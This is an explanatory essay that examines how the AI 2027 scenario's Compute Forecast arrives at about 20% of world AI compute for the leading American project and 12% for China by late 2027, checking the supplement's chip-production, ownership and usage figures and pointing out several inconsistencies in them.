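# Compute shares and the US and Chinese research speedups in AI 2027

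## What are the compute shares in AI 2027, and what are they for?

AI 2027 is a month-by-month scenario of how AI might develop up to the end of 2027 and what might come after. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts the future of AI, published it on April 3, 2025. Much of the story is a race between the United States and China to build AI systems that can do AI research themselves. In the AI Futures Project's *Summary* of the story, China falls behind in large part because it lacks computing power, or compute. In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, Dean (2025) gives the leading American project about 20% of the world's AI compute by the end of 2027 and a unified Chinese effort about 12%. The world total at that point is equal to 100 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, the standard advanced AI chip of 2024. These percentages are the compute shares, and they matter to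 the story because a developer with more compute can do research faster.

### The scenario and its two rivals

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) uses a fictional company for each side to avoid singling out a real one. OpenBrain is the leading American developer, with the others three to nine months behind it. DeepCent is the leading Chinese developer, a stand-in for companies such as DeepSeek, Tencent and Alibaba. In the scenario, China's leadership begins to nationalize the country's AI research in mid-2026. Over the following year, the best researchers merge into a collective led by DeepCent, and most new chips go to the Centralized Development Zone (CDZ), a single site at the Tianwan nuclear power plant.

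In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, American companies together have 70% of the world's compute in August 2027, but they compete with one another, so OpenBrain can use only its own part. By then, DeepCent uses almost all of China's compute. The shares therefore compare one American company with all of China.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, wrote the content of AI 2027 with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it in a livelier style. Dean, who wrote the compute supplement, specializes in forecasting the production and use of AI chips, according to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page. The project's *Research* page lists four more supplements, on when AI will code better than any person, how fast superintelligence follows, what goals the AIs end up with and how easily spies could steal the AIs. The one on superintelligence,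 *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), gives the fullest definition of a research speedup.

The dates in AI 2027 are earlier than its authors' central estimate. When it was published, they considered 2027 the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, but their medians were somewhat later. In early 2026, their follow-up for the AI Futures Project, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared the story's predictions for 2025 with events and reported that progress on the quantitative measures had run at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace.

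### What the shares count

Dean counts only AI-relevant compute, which he defines as chips with a total processing performance (TPP, a measure of arithmetic speed) of at least 4,000 and a TPP divided by chip area of at least 4. He set these thresholds just below the A100, Nvidia's best chip of 2021. The H100 scores about 15,800 and 19.4, so roughly any chip at least a quarter as efficient as an H100 counts.

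Dean then converts everything into H100-equivalents (H100e), units of processing performance equal to one H100. Nvidia's later B200 chip counts as 2.5 H100e because it has 2.5 times the performance. The compute stock, all the AI-relevant compute in existence at a date, is therefore measured by performance rather than by number of chips. Dean expects manufacturers to produce the equivalent of 25 million H100-sized chips in 2027, which will add 60 million H100e to the stock because chips will be better by then.

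The H100e works best as a measure of training compute. A chip running a finished model is often limited by its memory bandwidth rather than by how fast it does arithmetic, so Dean uses memory bandwidth instead to estimate how many AI researchers a company could run. Two developers with the same number of H100e could in principle run quite different numbers of AI researchers.

An actor's "share" of the world's chip stock can mean three things. Its ownership share is the part it owns. Its usage share is the part it uses, whether it owns or rents the chips. These two differ because much of the industry rents. For example, Microsoft owns chips that OpenAI uses, and Amazon owns chips that Anthropic uses. An actor's AGI-development share is the part it uses to develop and run frontier AI, which excludes uses such as choosing posts for a social media feed.

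Suppose the world has 100 million H100e and a company owns 5 million of them. It rents another 5 million from a cloud provider, so it uses 10 million in total. It uses 2 million of those to recommend videos to its customers and the other 8 million to train and run its frontier models. The company's ownership share is 5%, its usage share 10% and its AGI-development share 8%. Each of these can accurately be called "its share of the world's compute", so it is easy to make the mistake of comparing one company's ownership share of 5% with a rival's AGI-development share of 8%.

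Both of Dean's headline figures are AGI-development shares. For the leader, he used OpenAI as an illustration and counted all the compute it uses as frontier work, so its usage share and its AGI-development share are the same. For China, he excluded the roughly one-tenth of its compute that he expects to go to other uses. If the shares were measured by ownership instead, the American leader would be behind. Dean expects the leading company to own only about 6% of the world's compute at the end of 2027, and China's four big owners (ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu) to own about 8%.

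The compute ratio is the leader's share divided by China's, about 1.7 at the end of 2027. The scenario text gives slightly different shares for August of that year, 20% for OpenBrain and 10% for China, which make the ratio 2. Lowering China's share by two percentage points is enough to raise the ratio by a fifth.

### What a developer does with its compute

A developer needs compute to train its models. Once the models are good enough to do research, it also needs compute to run them as researchers and to run the experiments they design. In June 2027 of the story, OpenBrain spends 6% of its compute on running 250,000 copies of Agent-3, its best model at the time, and 25% on experiments.

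Experiments get four times as much compute as AI researchers because testing an idea about training AI usually means training something. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe a typical month at a developer. One big training run takes most of the compute, and teams of researchers divide up the rest. Each team does one small training run a week, with even smaller runs in between to find bugs. Ideas that work at small scale move to a larger scale, and a few end up in the big run. An AI that writes the code for an experiment in a minute still has to wait for the experiment to finish. So compute can hold research back even when researchers are plentiful, which is why Dean keeps the share for AI researchers at about 6% through 2027. A larger share would add labor but leave too few chips for experiments.

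Other forecasters have put the same dependence into an equation. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) starts from the assumption that algorithms improve at the rate

*dA/dt* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

Here *A* is how far better algorithms stretch a given amount of training compute, *E* is experiment compute (compute spent on research experiments), and β and λ are positive constants. The model separately multiplies training compute by *A* to get a system's capability. The constant β makes each further percentage gain harder to find. The constant λ sets how much experiments matter. If λ is 1, a developer with twice the experiment compute improves its algorithms twice as fast, and if it is 0.5, only about 1.4 times as fast. The equation is an assumption taken from the economics of ideas, so it is not evidence that experiment compute limits AI research. It also has no separate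 term for the number or skill of the researchers, which automation would change.

People disagree about how strongly compute limits AI research. Some critics of the scenario think that compute drives most AI progress and that more or better researchers would add little. Kokotajlo and Lifland agree that experiments need compute and say they allowed for it. But they expect AI researchers to choose much better experiments and so learn more from the same chips.

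A developer uses only part of its compute for research. It also uses some to generate training data and monitor its AIs, and a good deal to answer customers' requests. Dean estimates that in 2024 OpenAI used 33% of its compute for customers and 4% for experiments. He expects the leading company to use 13% for customers and 35% for experiments in the last quarter of 2027. Two developers with equal AGI-development shares could therefore do very different amounts of research, depending on how many customers they serve.

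Dean gave each section of his supplement a confidence label. He rates the section on distribution, the source of both headline shares, "Uncertain but informed" and calls it a forecast from limited public information. He rates the section on how the leading company splits its own compute "Exploratory and uncertain", a best guess rather than an informed forecast. He notes that the distribution figures depend relatively little on the AI 2027 story, while the split depends far more on AI advancing as quickly as it does there. Any figure for experiment compute needs both sections. Multiplying the leader's share at the end of 2027 by the 35% for experiments gives 7% of the world's compute, which is no more certain than the 35%. Dean broke down compute use only for the leading company, so there is no matching figure for China.

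### How the authors measure a research speedup

AI 2027 expresses research speed as an AI R&D progress multiplier, which is defined in an appendix by Kokotajlo and colleagues. In early 2026 of the story, OpenBrain has a multiplier of 1.5, which means that with AI help it makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in 1.5 weeks without.

AI 2027 splits AI progress into two parts, using more compute and finding better algorithms that get more out of the same compute. The multiplier applies only to the algorithms, which AI 2027 credits with about half of current progress. If each part contributes 0.5 in a normal year, a multiplier of 1.5 raises the algorithms' part to 0.75 and leaves the other at 0.5, so total progress rises by 25%, not 50%. By June 2027 OpenBrain's multiplier is 10, but AI 2027 estimates that its total progress is only about five times as fast as normal, because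 its compute still grows at the ordinary rate.

The multiplier covers the whole research process, including the wait for experiments, so an AI that codes 30 times faster than a person does not produce a multiplier of 30. It compares progress with what people would have achieved without AI, so it can stay high even as progress slows to a halt. AI 2027 gives the example of a training cost that halves every year under ordinary research. With a multiplier of 100, it would halve every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten times in all. After a few weeks, the AIs would reach the same limits that human researchers would have reached after five or ten years.

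Kokotajlo and Lifland define the multiplier as the number of weeks of work without AI that equal one week with it, when neither side of the comparison may add much compute. For every company, they set the human staff and the compute at the levels that OpenBrain's growth trend implies, and only the AI systems are the company's own. Otherwise, they explain, a company could raise its multiplier just by dismissing staff. DeepCent's multiplier therefore describes how much its AIs would speed up a project with OpenBrain's staff and chips. DeepCent's own shortage of chips lowers the multiplier only to the extent that it has already made DeepCent's AIs worse. To work out how fast the Chinese project moves relative to the American one, a reader needs the compute shares as well as the multipliers.

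## How did the supplement reach 20% for the leading American project?

Dean forecasts how much AI compute the world will have, then who will own it and use it. Published figures on chip supply, company spending and OpenAI's costs support his starting estimate that OpenAI used about 5% of the world's compute at the end of 2024. He bases the rise to 20% three years later mostly on his judgment about which companies will get the new chips.

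### How much compute will exist

Dean estimates the compute stock at the end of 2024 by adding up a few years of production. He estimates that Nvidia shipped 1.2 million H100e in 2023 and had about 60% of the market, so all manufacturers together made 2 million. He assumes that another 2 million already existed and estimates that manufacturers made 5 million in 2024. His figure for the stock is 8.5 million, slightly less than the 9 million total, because he assumes that a chip lasts roughly four years.

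For later years, Dean multiplies the number of chips by the average new chip's efficiency, meaning its performance per unit of chip area. He counts chips in H100-sized pieces of silicon, so a chip does not become more efficient just by being larger.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of new chips (H100 = 1) | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
| Production (millions of H100-sized chips) | 5.5 | 9 | 16 | 25 |
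| New compute (millions of H100e) | 5 | 11 | 25 | 60 |
| Compute stock at year's end (millions of H100e) | 8.5 | 18 | 40 | 100 |

In 2025, for example, 9 million H100-sized chips with 1.22 times the H100's efficiency add 11 million H100e. Dean projects that efficiency will grow 1.35x a year and production 1.65x, for combined growth of about 2.2x, which he rounds to 2.25x. At that rate, 8.5 million H100e grow to 97 million in three years, close to his figure of 100 million.

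The 1.35x is a historical trend measured by Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI. Dean checked it against Nvidia's planned chips. He expected the R200, the standard chip of 2027, to be six times as fast as an H100 with 2.4 times as much silicon. That would make it 2.5 times as efficient per unit of silicon after three years, which matches 1.35x a year. For 2027 he uses 2.4, slightly above the trend of 2.2, because he expects AI to be helping design chips by then. The difference adds about 5 million H100e, so roughly 5% of the final stock depends on the AI progress that AI 2027 predicts.

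AI chip production depends on silicon wafers, packaging (joining processors to their memory) and high-bandwidth memory. Dean does not expect a wafer shortage before 2028. In 2023, AI chips used at most 3% of the relevant capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of them. Even if AI chip production doubled every year, it would need only about 40% of that capacity by 2027.

Packaging and memory are tighter constraints. Manufacturers expanded both about 2.5x in 2024, but TSMC planned to expand packaging by only 1.6x a year through 2026, and SK Hynix, the largest maker of this memory, projected 1.6x growth in demand. Dean expects capacity for both to double every year. He then divides by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to make, which gives 1.65x, very close to the manufacturers' figures.

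Dean's estimate of 18 million H100e for the 2025 compute stock has held up reasonably well. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts the compute sold by the end of that year at about 20 million H100e, with about 16 million running if chips take three months to install. In *Europe 2031*, a later scenario that builds on Dean's forecast, compute growth slows from about 2.2x a year to 1.25x by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of the lithography machines that print advanced chips. Dean also expects a slowdown, but only after 2027.

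An error in the estimate of the world's compute stock would change how much compute each side has, but not the ratio between them. If the world had only 80 million H100e at the end of 2027, a 20% share would be 16 million and a 12% share 9.6 million, and the ratio would still be 1.7.

### Who will own the chips

Epoch AI had estimated that at the start of 2024 Microsoft and Meta each had between 150,000 and 600,000 H100e, and Google and Amazon each had between 400,000 and 1.4 million. Dean chose values near the middle of these ranges and added what each company acquired during the year. His figures imply that Google began with about 0.8 million H100e. It then gained 1 million, which brought its share of the world's stock to 21%. If Google had started at the low end of Epoch AI's range, with the same gain and the same world total, its share would have been 16%. At the high end, it would have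 been 28%.

For the 2024 purchases, Dean used estimates by Omdia, a technology consultancy. For 2025, he started from companies' announced budgets and estimated how much of each would go to AI servers.

| Company | 2024 server spending | H100e gained in 2024 | Announced 2025 budget | Part spent on servers, 2024 → 2025 | 2025 server spending | H100e gained in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $32B | 0.8M | $80B | 55% → 70% | $56B | 2.4M |
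| Amazon | $26B | 0.7M | $100B | 33% → 48% | $48B | 2.2M |
| Google | $22B | 1.0M | $75B | 42% → 58% | $44B | 2.2M |
| Meta | $20B | 0.55M | $65B | 50% → 54% | $35B | 1.6M |
| xAI | $7B | 0.2M | $30B, all for servers | – | $30B | 1.3M |

Even the 2024 spending figures are partly estimates. According to a Financial Times article in the NZ Herald, Omdia combines companies' disclosed capital spending with server shipment data and supply chain intelligence. The article describes the figures as spending on servers in general, while Dean labels them spending on AI servers.

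Converting chips into H100e adds more uncertainty, especially for companies that design their own. By Omdia's count, Microsoft acquired 485,000 Nvidia Hopper chips (the H100's generation), 96,000 AMD chips and about 200,000 of its own design. The total of about 781,000 is near Dean's 800,000 H100e. Google acquired 169,000 Hopper chips and about 1.5 million of its own, so each of its own chips has to count as a little over half an H100 to reach Dean's 1 million H100e. Dean's 200,000 for xAI matches the Omdia figure in Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft bought twice as many Nvidia Hopper GPUs as other big tech*, but that figure also includes Tesla.

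The 2025 budgets were public, but Dean estimated the share of each that would go to servers. He raised that share from its 2024 level for all four established companies. At the 2024 shares, their server spending would have come to about $141 billion instead of $183 billion. He also estimated that most of the companies would pay about $22,000 per H100e in 2025, compared with $36,000–$39,000 the year before.

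The resulting purchases are hard to reconcile with Dean's production forecast. The five companies gain 9.7 million H100e in 2025, or 88% of the 11 million he expects the world to produce, compared with about 65% of production in 2024. Such purchases would raise their combined ownership share from 64% to about 84% in one year, yet he gives them only 72% at the end of 2027. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* gives 71% for the last quarter of 2025, for a slightly different five (Oracle instead of xAI). Dean's ownership shares for 2027 are therefore more plausible than his 2025 purchases, but he cannot have reached those shares by simply extrapolating from the purchases.

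| Owner | End of 2024 | End of 2027 | Dean's reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 13% | 18% | It builds aggressively to supply OpenAI |
| Google | 21% | 18% | It already has a lot of compute, so it expands more slowly |
| Amazon | 16% | 18% | Anthropic's demand and its own AI work justify more building |
| Meta | 12% | 9% | Its mostly open models bring in less revenue |
| xAI | 2% | 9% | It spends about $100 billion on hardware by 2027 |
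| Leading AI company | – | 6% | It starts building its own data centers in late 2026 |
| Rest of the US | 18% | 9% | Larger buyers crowd out smaller ones |
| China's four big owners | 9% | 8% | Export controls make chips slightly harder to get |
| Rest of the world | 9% | 5% | Larger buyers crowd out smaller ones |

(Amazon's 16% is what remains after subtracting the other 2024 shares from 100%.)

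Dean explains why each share rises or falls, but usually not why it changes by a particular amount. For example, it is a judgment call that Microsoft gains five points rather than three. The 6% for the leading AI company is easier to follow, because he expects it to spend about $90 billion, which would buy 6 million H100e, or 6% of the world's stock, at his 2027 cost of $15,000 per H100e. His figures for Meta don't quite agree. He gives it 9% of 100 million H100e, or 9 million, but also writes that its compute grows to 7.5 million.

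### Who will use the chips

The starting share of 5% is based on OpenAI's reported costs, from which Dean estimates that the company rented an average of 250,000 H100s during 2024, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, with Microsoft supplying the most. Elsewhere in the supplement, he cites a New York Times report that OpenAI expected to spend $5.4 billion on computing that year, or about $2.50 per chip per hour. He assumes that most of the growth came late in the year, and so estimates that OpenAI finished with 460,000 H100e, or 5.4% of the world's stock.

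| User | End of 2024 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5% | 20% |
| Anthropic | 4% | 11% |
| Google, AGI development | 6% | 16% |
| xAI | 2% | 12% |
| Meta, AGI development | 4% | 6% |
| Rest of the US | 23% | 11% |
| Rest of the world, excluding China | 18% | 11% |

Google's 16% comes from Dean's expectation that it will own 18% of the world's compute and devote 90% of that to developing AGI, up from about 30% in 2024. Meta's 6% corresponds to 80% of the 7.5 million H100e, so he used the lower of his two figures for the company.

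Dean's figure for xAI contains a mistake or an unexplained change. He writes that the company uses exactly the compute it owns, but lists it as owning 9% and using 12%. The 9% figure fits better, because the usage shares then add up to about 101%, compared with about 104% if xAI uses 12%. Both totals include China and the compute that Google and Meta use for other purposes.

The supplement's text gives reasons for OpenAI's 20% but no such calculation. Dean explains that OpenAI and Anthropic will grow aggressively, that Microsoft and Amazon will build data centers for them as their investors, and that both developers will eventually own some data centers themselves. He then gives the two shares. He links to a spreadsheet model beside his production table, so any formula for the 20% would have to be there.

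This division is at least compatible with his ownership forecast, in which Microsoft, Amazon, the smaller American providers and the leading AI company together own 51% of the world's compute in 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic use 31% between them, which leaves 20% for Microsoft's and Amazon's own products and all their other customers. But many other divisions would fit too. For example, OpenAI could have 15% and Anthropic 16% without changing who owns the chips.

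In 2024 these same providers owned 47% of the world's compute, and OpenAI and Anthropic used only 9%. Nearly all of the two developers' forecast gain therefore comes from using a larger part of the providers' compute. Other customers would not have to give up compute. The rest of the US falls from 23% of the stock to 11%, but the stock grows so much that the rest of the US would still have more than five times as much compute as before. OpenAI, however, would have to obtain about a fifth of all the compute the world adds over the three years, or about 40% of what these providers add.

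To reach 20% of the world's compute, OpenAI would need a great deal of money. Dean projects that the leading company's annual compute costs will rise from $6 billion in 2024 to $100 billion in 2027, while its revenue rises from $4 billion to $140 billion. He says these financial projections depend far more on the AI 2027 story than his distribution of compute does. If AI agents were less useful than in the story and revenue grew more slowly, the leader would find it harder to pay for that share. The AI Futures Project reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion by the end of 2025, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario.

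### The path from 5% to 20%

Dean has the leading company's compute growing about 40-fold between the end of 2024 and the end of 2027. He attributes a factor of about 10 to the growing stock and about 4 to the growing share. With his unrounded figures, the calculation is:

- Stock: 100 million ÷ 8.5 million = 11.8
- Share: 20% ÷ 5.4% = 3.7
- Leader's compute: 11.8 × 3.7 ≈ 43, from 460,000 H100e to 20 million

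The supplement is inconsistent about how fast the leading project's share grows. In one place it uses 1.5x a year, which would take the share from 5.4% to about 18% in three years. In another it uses 1.4x, which would take the share to only about 15%. Reaching 20% requires about 1.55x. The supplement also has leading companies' shares roughly tripling, but that describes the leading developers as a group, and OpenAI's share grows faster than most.

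Dean's forecast of OpenBrain's training runs uses several intermediate values for the company's share. He multiplies the world's stock of compute by that share to get OpenBrain's total compute, then multiplies the total by the fraction used for training.

| Model | Training period | World stock (H100e) | OpenBrain's share | OpenBrain's compute (H100e) | Part used for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
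| Agent-0 | Oct 2024 – May 2025 | 10M | 6% | 0.6M | 40% |
| Agent-1 | Jul 2025 – Feb 2026 | 18M | 9% | 1.6M | 40% |
| Agent-2 | Apr 2026 – Mar 2027 | 38M | 14% | 5.3M | 36% |
| Agent-3 | Mar – Aug 2027 | 60M | 16% | 9.6M | 24% |
| Agent-4 | Aug – Dec 2027 | 80M | 18% | 14.4M | 20% |

This leaves about 650,000 H100e for training Agent-1. An H100 can do roughly 10^15 operations a second. Running at 30% of that speed for eight months, the chips would do about 4 × 10^27 operations, which is Dean's figure for the model. The last row shows 18% because it is an average over several months, and OpenBrain reaches 20% only at the end of December.

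The growing share accounts for much of one of AI 2027's best-known predictions, that developers will train AIs with 1,000 times as much compute as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. In Dean's calculation, Agent-2 reaches that level when OpenBrain has 14% of the world's compute. If OpenBrain's share had stayed at 6%, the same calculation would give only about 430 times GPT-4's compute.

Training runs are a poor way to check the share itself, however. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project judged that compute growth was mostly on pace but that probably no leading company had yet done a training run much larger than GPT-4.5's, though it was very unsure about this. OpenAI had released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. A developer could also have all the compute Dean forecast but spend it on many smaller runs, experiments or serving customers.

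### Which company the 20% describes

The figure depends on Dean's choice of OpenAI as his example of a leader. If Google led instead, the leader's AGI-development share would be 16%, and the compute ratio with China would fall from 1.7 to 1.3.

In a footnote on data center ownership, Dean explains why he modeled a single leading company. He expects a lead to compound, because a company with better AI earns more money to spend on compute and can automate more of its research. He says he is relatively uncertain about this and that his projections for the leader could stand for the top one to three companies. For the 20% figure, this must mean that more than one company might each have about 20%, since his usage forecast gives OpenAI alone that share. If three companies split 20% equally, each would have less than 7%, well below China's 12%.

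The AI Futures Project estimated that the top American developers were zero to two months apart in early 2026, whereas OpenBrain leads by three to nine months in the story. A closer race gives investors less reason to favor one developer. If OpenAI and Anthropic divided their combined 31% equally, each would have 15.5%, and Google would have the most, with 16%.

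## How did the supplement reach 12% for China?

Dean reaches 12% by estimating that China will use about 13% of the world's compute at the end of 2027 and that 90% of this will go to developing AGI. The 13% is close to his estimate for 2024, but the 90% is more than four times as high as in 2024 because he expects China to pool its chips in one national project. The 12% therefore depends more on his political forecast than on his forecast about chips.

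### China's total compute

For the end of 2024, Dean starts with the four big Chinese owners, which have 9% of the world's compute and use essentially all of it. He adds half of the 9% in his "rest of the world" category. The total is 9% + 4.5% = 13.5%, which he rounds to 14%, or about 1.2 million H100e.

He assigns half of the category's compute to China because much of that compute is in Malaysia and Singapore, where he thinks Chinese companies probably use it or smuggle the chips into China. This evidence is thin, because he doesn't estimate how much compute the two countries have or how much of it Chinese companies use. His argument supports a third or two-thirds as well as it supports a half. China's total would be 12% with a third and 15% with two-thirds.

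It is also unclear what the half includes. Dean's list of owners has no entry for Chinese companies outside the big four, so DeepSeek's chips must fall under "rest of the world" even if they are in China. Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad from American owners, which the calculation would miss because it adds only compute from the other two groups. Both points would raise China's total, unless Dean has overestimated what Chinese companies use in Malaysia and Singapore.

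*Why America Wins*, the AI Futures Project's follow-up post about the compute gap, similarly puts China at about 15% of the advanced chips in 2024, the United States at 75% and everyone else at 10%. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) also gives 75% and 15%, but it counts supercomputers by location, not by who uses them. If 15% of the world's compute was inside China, any compute that Chinese companies used in Malaysia would be additional. Dean's 14% already includes compute outside China, so the two figures agree less closely than they seem to.

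Dean forecasts that the big four's ownership share will dip only to 8% by the end of 2027 because he expects the United States to keep enforcing its export controls poorly. He also expects Chinese factories to make large quantities of chips about three years behind Nvidia's. He assumes chips improve by 1.35x a year, so Nvidia's would be about 2.5 times as efficient. Even at 8%, the big four would own ten times as many H100e as in 2024, because the world's stock would grow so much.

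However, his total of 13% does not follow from the method he used for 2024, which would add half of the rest of the world's 5% to the big four's 8% and give 10.5%. China would have to use the full 5% to reach 13%. Dean does write that smuggling to other Chinese companies makes China's total significantly higher than the big four's share, which could explain part of the difference, but he doesn't give a figure. With a total of 10.5%, China's AGI-development share would be about 9.5% instead of 12%, and the compute ratio would be 2.1 instead of 1.7.

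### The part that goes to AGI development

Dean expects China to change what it does with its compute far more than it changes its share of the world's stock.

| | End of 2024 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| World's compute stock (H100e) | 8.5M | 100M |
| China's usage share | 14% | 13% |
| Part used for AGI development | 20% | 90% |
| China's AGI-development share | 3% | 12% |
| China's compute for AGI development (H100e) | 0.24M | 11.7M |

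The 2024 column follows his account of the recent past. In his projection for 2027, he describes the same starting point differently, with 40% of China's compute going to AGI development and a share of 2%. Only the first pair of numbers works:

- 14% × 20% = 2.8%, which rounds to 3%
- 14% × 40% = 5.6%, not 2%

For a share of 2%, China would have to use only about 14% of its compute for AGI development. The mistake does not affect the final 12%, which is 13% × 90% regardless of the starting point. But it does affect the size of the increase Dean is predicting, which is 4.5-fold if the starting point is 20% and only 2.25-fold if it is 40%.

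All of the growth in China's AGI-development share comes from this reallocation, because China's share of total compute falls slightly. If China still used only 20% of its compute for AGI development in 2027, its AGI-development share would be 2.6%. The absolute amount of compute China uses for AGI development grows about 49-fold, because its total compute grows 11-fold, from 1.2 million to 13 million H100e, and the reallocation multiplies that by 4.5. This is slightly more than the 43-fold growth that Dean forecasts for the leading American company.

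Dean's figure for Google is also 90%, so he is holding China to the same standard. But Google can make that decision alone. In China, several companies would have to give up compute that now serves their customers, or the government would have to make them.

Comparing China's 12% with one American company's 20% also assumes that the Chinese developers work as one. Dean's 3% for 2024 was the total for the whole country, and the AI Futures Project puts DeepSeek alone at barely 1%. If four Chinese developers split the 12% equally in 2027 and worked separately, each would have 3%, less than a sixth of the American leader's share. China could move its compute from recommendation systems to frontier AI without merging its developers, so the headline comparison depends on two separate predictions.

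### The 3 million H100e of mid-2026

Kokotajlo and colleagues also give China 12% of the world's compute in the scenario's mid-2026, but this figure covers all of China's compute, not only the part for AGI development. In a note to the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland put China's total at 3 million H100e, up from 1.5 million a year earlier. That fits Dean's forecast fairly well. He forecasts that the world's stock will grow from 18 million H100e at the end of 2025 to 40 million at the end of 2026, so it would be about 27 million in mid-2026, and 3 million is 11% of that.

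The note lists three sources for the additional 1.5 million H100e:

| Source | Chips | H100e | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled Nvidia GB300s | 60,000 | 450,000 | 7.5 |
| Huawei Ascend 910Cs | 2 million | 800,000 | 0.4 |
| Legal imports, such as Nvidia's H20 and B20 | about 1 million | 250,000 | 0.25 |

More than half of the new compute comes from Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, and 30% comes from smuggling. Both sources are hard to observe, and later estimates divide China's supply quite differently.

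The conversion for Huawei's chips looks too low. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, a system of 384 Ascend 910Cs can do 300 × 10^15 operations a second, or about 0.8 × 10^15 per chip, compared with roughly 10^15 for an H100. At 0.8 H100e each, 2 million Ascends would add 1.6 million H100e instead of 800,000. China's total would then be 3.8 million H100e, or about 14% of the world's stock.

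The number of chips may be too high, though. One participant in *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, estimated that Huawei had enough parts for only 1.1 million Ascend 910Cs. At 0.8 H100e each, those would add about 900,000 H100e, close to the figure in the note. Kokotajlo and Lifland may therefore have reached a reasonable total by overestimating the number of chips and underestimating the performance of each.

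Some of the legal imports probably shouldn't count. They average 0.25 H100e each, which is about equal to Dean's performance floor of 4,000 TPP. Since the group is a mixture, its weaker chips would fall below the floor. Even removing the whole group would lower China's total by only 8%.

### How the chips come together

In mid-2026 of the scenario, the DeepCent-led collective uses almost half of China's compute, and over 80% of new chips go to the CDZ. The site already has enough power for what would be the world's largest single cluster, but it will not have enough chips to use all of that power for at least a year. Later notes give the site's size at two more dates, from which readers can calculate China's total.

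| Date in the scenario | China's compute (H100e) | In the CDZ | Used by the DeepCent-led project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 3M | Site just created | Almost 50% |
| February 2027 | 5M | 40% (2M) | – |
| August 2027 | 8.3M | 60% (5M) | 75% |
| December 2027 | 13M | 70% (9M) | 90% |

(The totals for 2027 are calculations from the other figures. The last row combines the scenario's 70% for the CDZ with Dean's 13% and 90%.)

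China can concentrate its chips this quickly because its stock grows so fast. Of the 13 million H100e it has at the end of 2027, about 10 million arrive after mid-2026. If 80% to 100% of those go to the CDZ, the site ends up with 8 to 10 million, or roughly 60% to 75% of the national total. The government has to control where nearly every new chip goes for a year and a half, but it doesn't have to move many old ones.

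Kokotajlo and Lifland explain why the shares aren't higher at the start. Much of China's older compute runs recommendation algorithms for the internet and social networks, and much of it is in small clusters spread across the country. Some companies have also already secured large orders of new chips and don't want to give all of them to the national effort. By the end of 2026, more than 90% of new chips go to the project.

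The companies also cooperate only loosely at first, so in mid-2026 the collective has almost 50% of China's compute in name but can't yet use it the way a single company could. They begin by sharing only ideas and finishing the work they have already started. By the end of 2026 they share model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI) and divide tasks between data centers. One site might do a large training run while another tests research ideas.

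In the scenario text, DeepCent uses almost all of China's compute in August 2027, but the figures in the note for that month add up to 75%. At 75%, DeepCent would have about 6.2 million H100e. Dean's growth rate implies a world stock of roughly 70 million by then, so DeepCent's share would be about 9%, near the 10% in the text. To reach Dean's 12% by the end of the year, DeepCent would have to nearly double its compute in four months and take over most of what other Chinese companies still use.

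Even then, it would have a harder time using its chips. China's chips are weaker on average and come in several types, so the project needs more of them, and they are harder to connect. They also lack CUDA, Nvidia's widely used software for programming its chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* reports that Huawei's newest links between chips carry less than half as much data as Nvidia's and work less well with mainstream AI software.

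An H100e measures a chip's potential speed, so the 12% doesn't account for any of this. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that fixing the difficulties mostly takes effort and testing, which makes it a good job for an AI. In the scenario, China steals Agent-2, OpenBrain's best model at the time, and within about a month the Chinese project uses its chips almost as efficiently as the Americans use theirs, whereas without the theft it would probably get less out of the same 12%.

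### CloudMatrix and the missing production forecast

The LessWrong discussion was mainly about Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a system of 384 linked Ascend chips. One participant complained that Dean's section on production "basically completely ignores China" and said that friends in South Korea had repeatedly called the work unserious because of the omission.

The complaint is fair about that section. Dean models TSMC and SK Hynix, which he says have about 90% and 60% of their markets, and assumes that the other manufacturers follow similar trends. He mentions Chinese manufacturing only in the section on distribution, and gives no quantity there. The only figure for Huawei's output, 2 million Ascends, is in the note to the scenario. A reader therefore can't tell from the supplement's text how China's share would change if Huawei made twice as many chips.

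CloudMatrix also matters because of how it connects its chips, which a count of H100e doesn't measure. Another participant explained that running a large reasoning model quickly takes a big group of chips with links so fast that the chips effectively share memory. Nvidia had a 72-chip system like this, and Google could do something similar with its own chips. Before CloudMatrix, China had nothing comparable, so even a large stock of chips would not have helped it much with such models. CloudMatrix gave China such a system by linking many weaker chips. SemiAnalysis puts an Ascend at a third of the performance of Nvidia's Blackwell (the generation that includes the B200), but Huawei's system has five times as many chips as Nvidia's, so it is about 1.7 times as fast overall.

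The same participant doubted that Huawei could build many of these systems. Huawei had imported all the processors and memory for the Ascend 910C, and ordered the processors from TSMC through intermediaries because TSMC's policy is not to sell to Huawei. Chinese factories could make similar processors, but with too many defects to expand production. However, SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, will have enough advanced capacity to make tens of millions of Ascend processors a year if it makes nothing else. That estimate leaves out memory, which may limit production more than processor capacity does.

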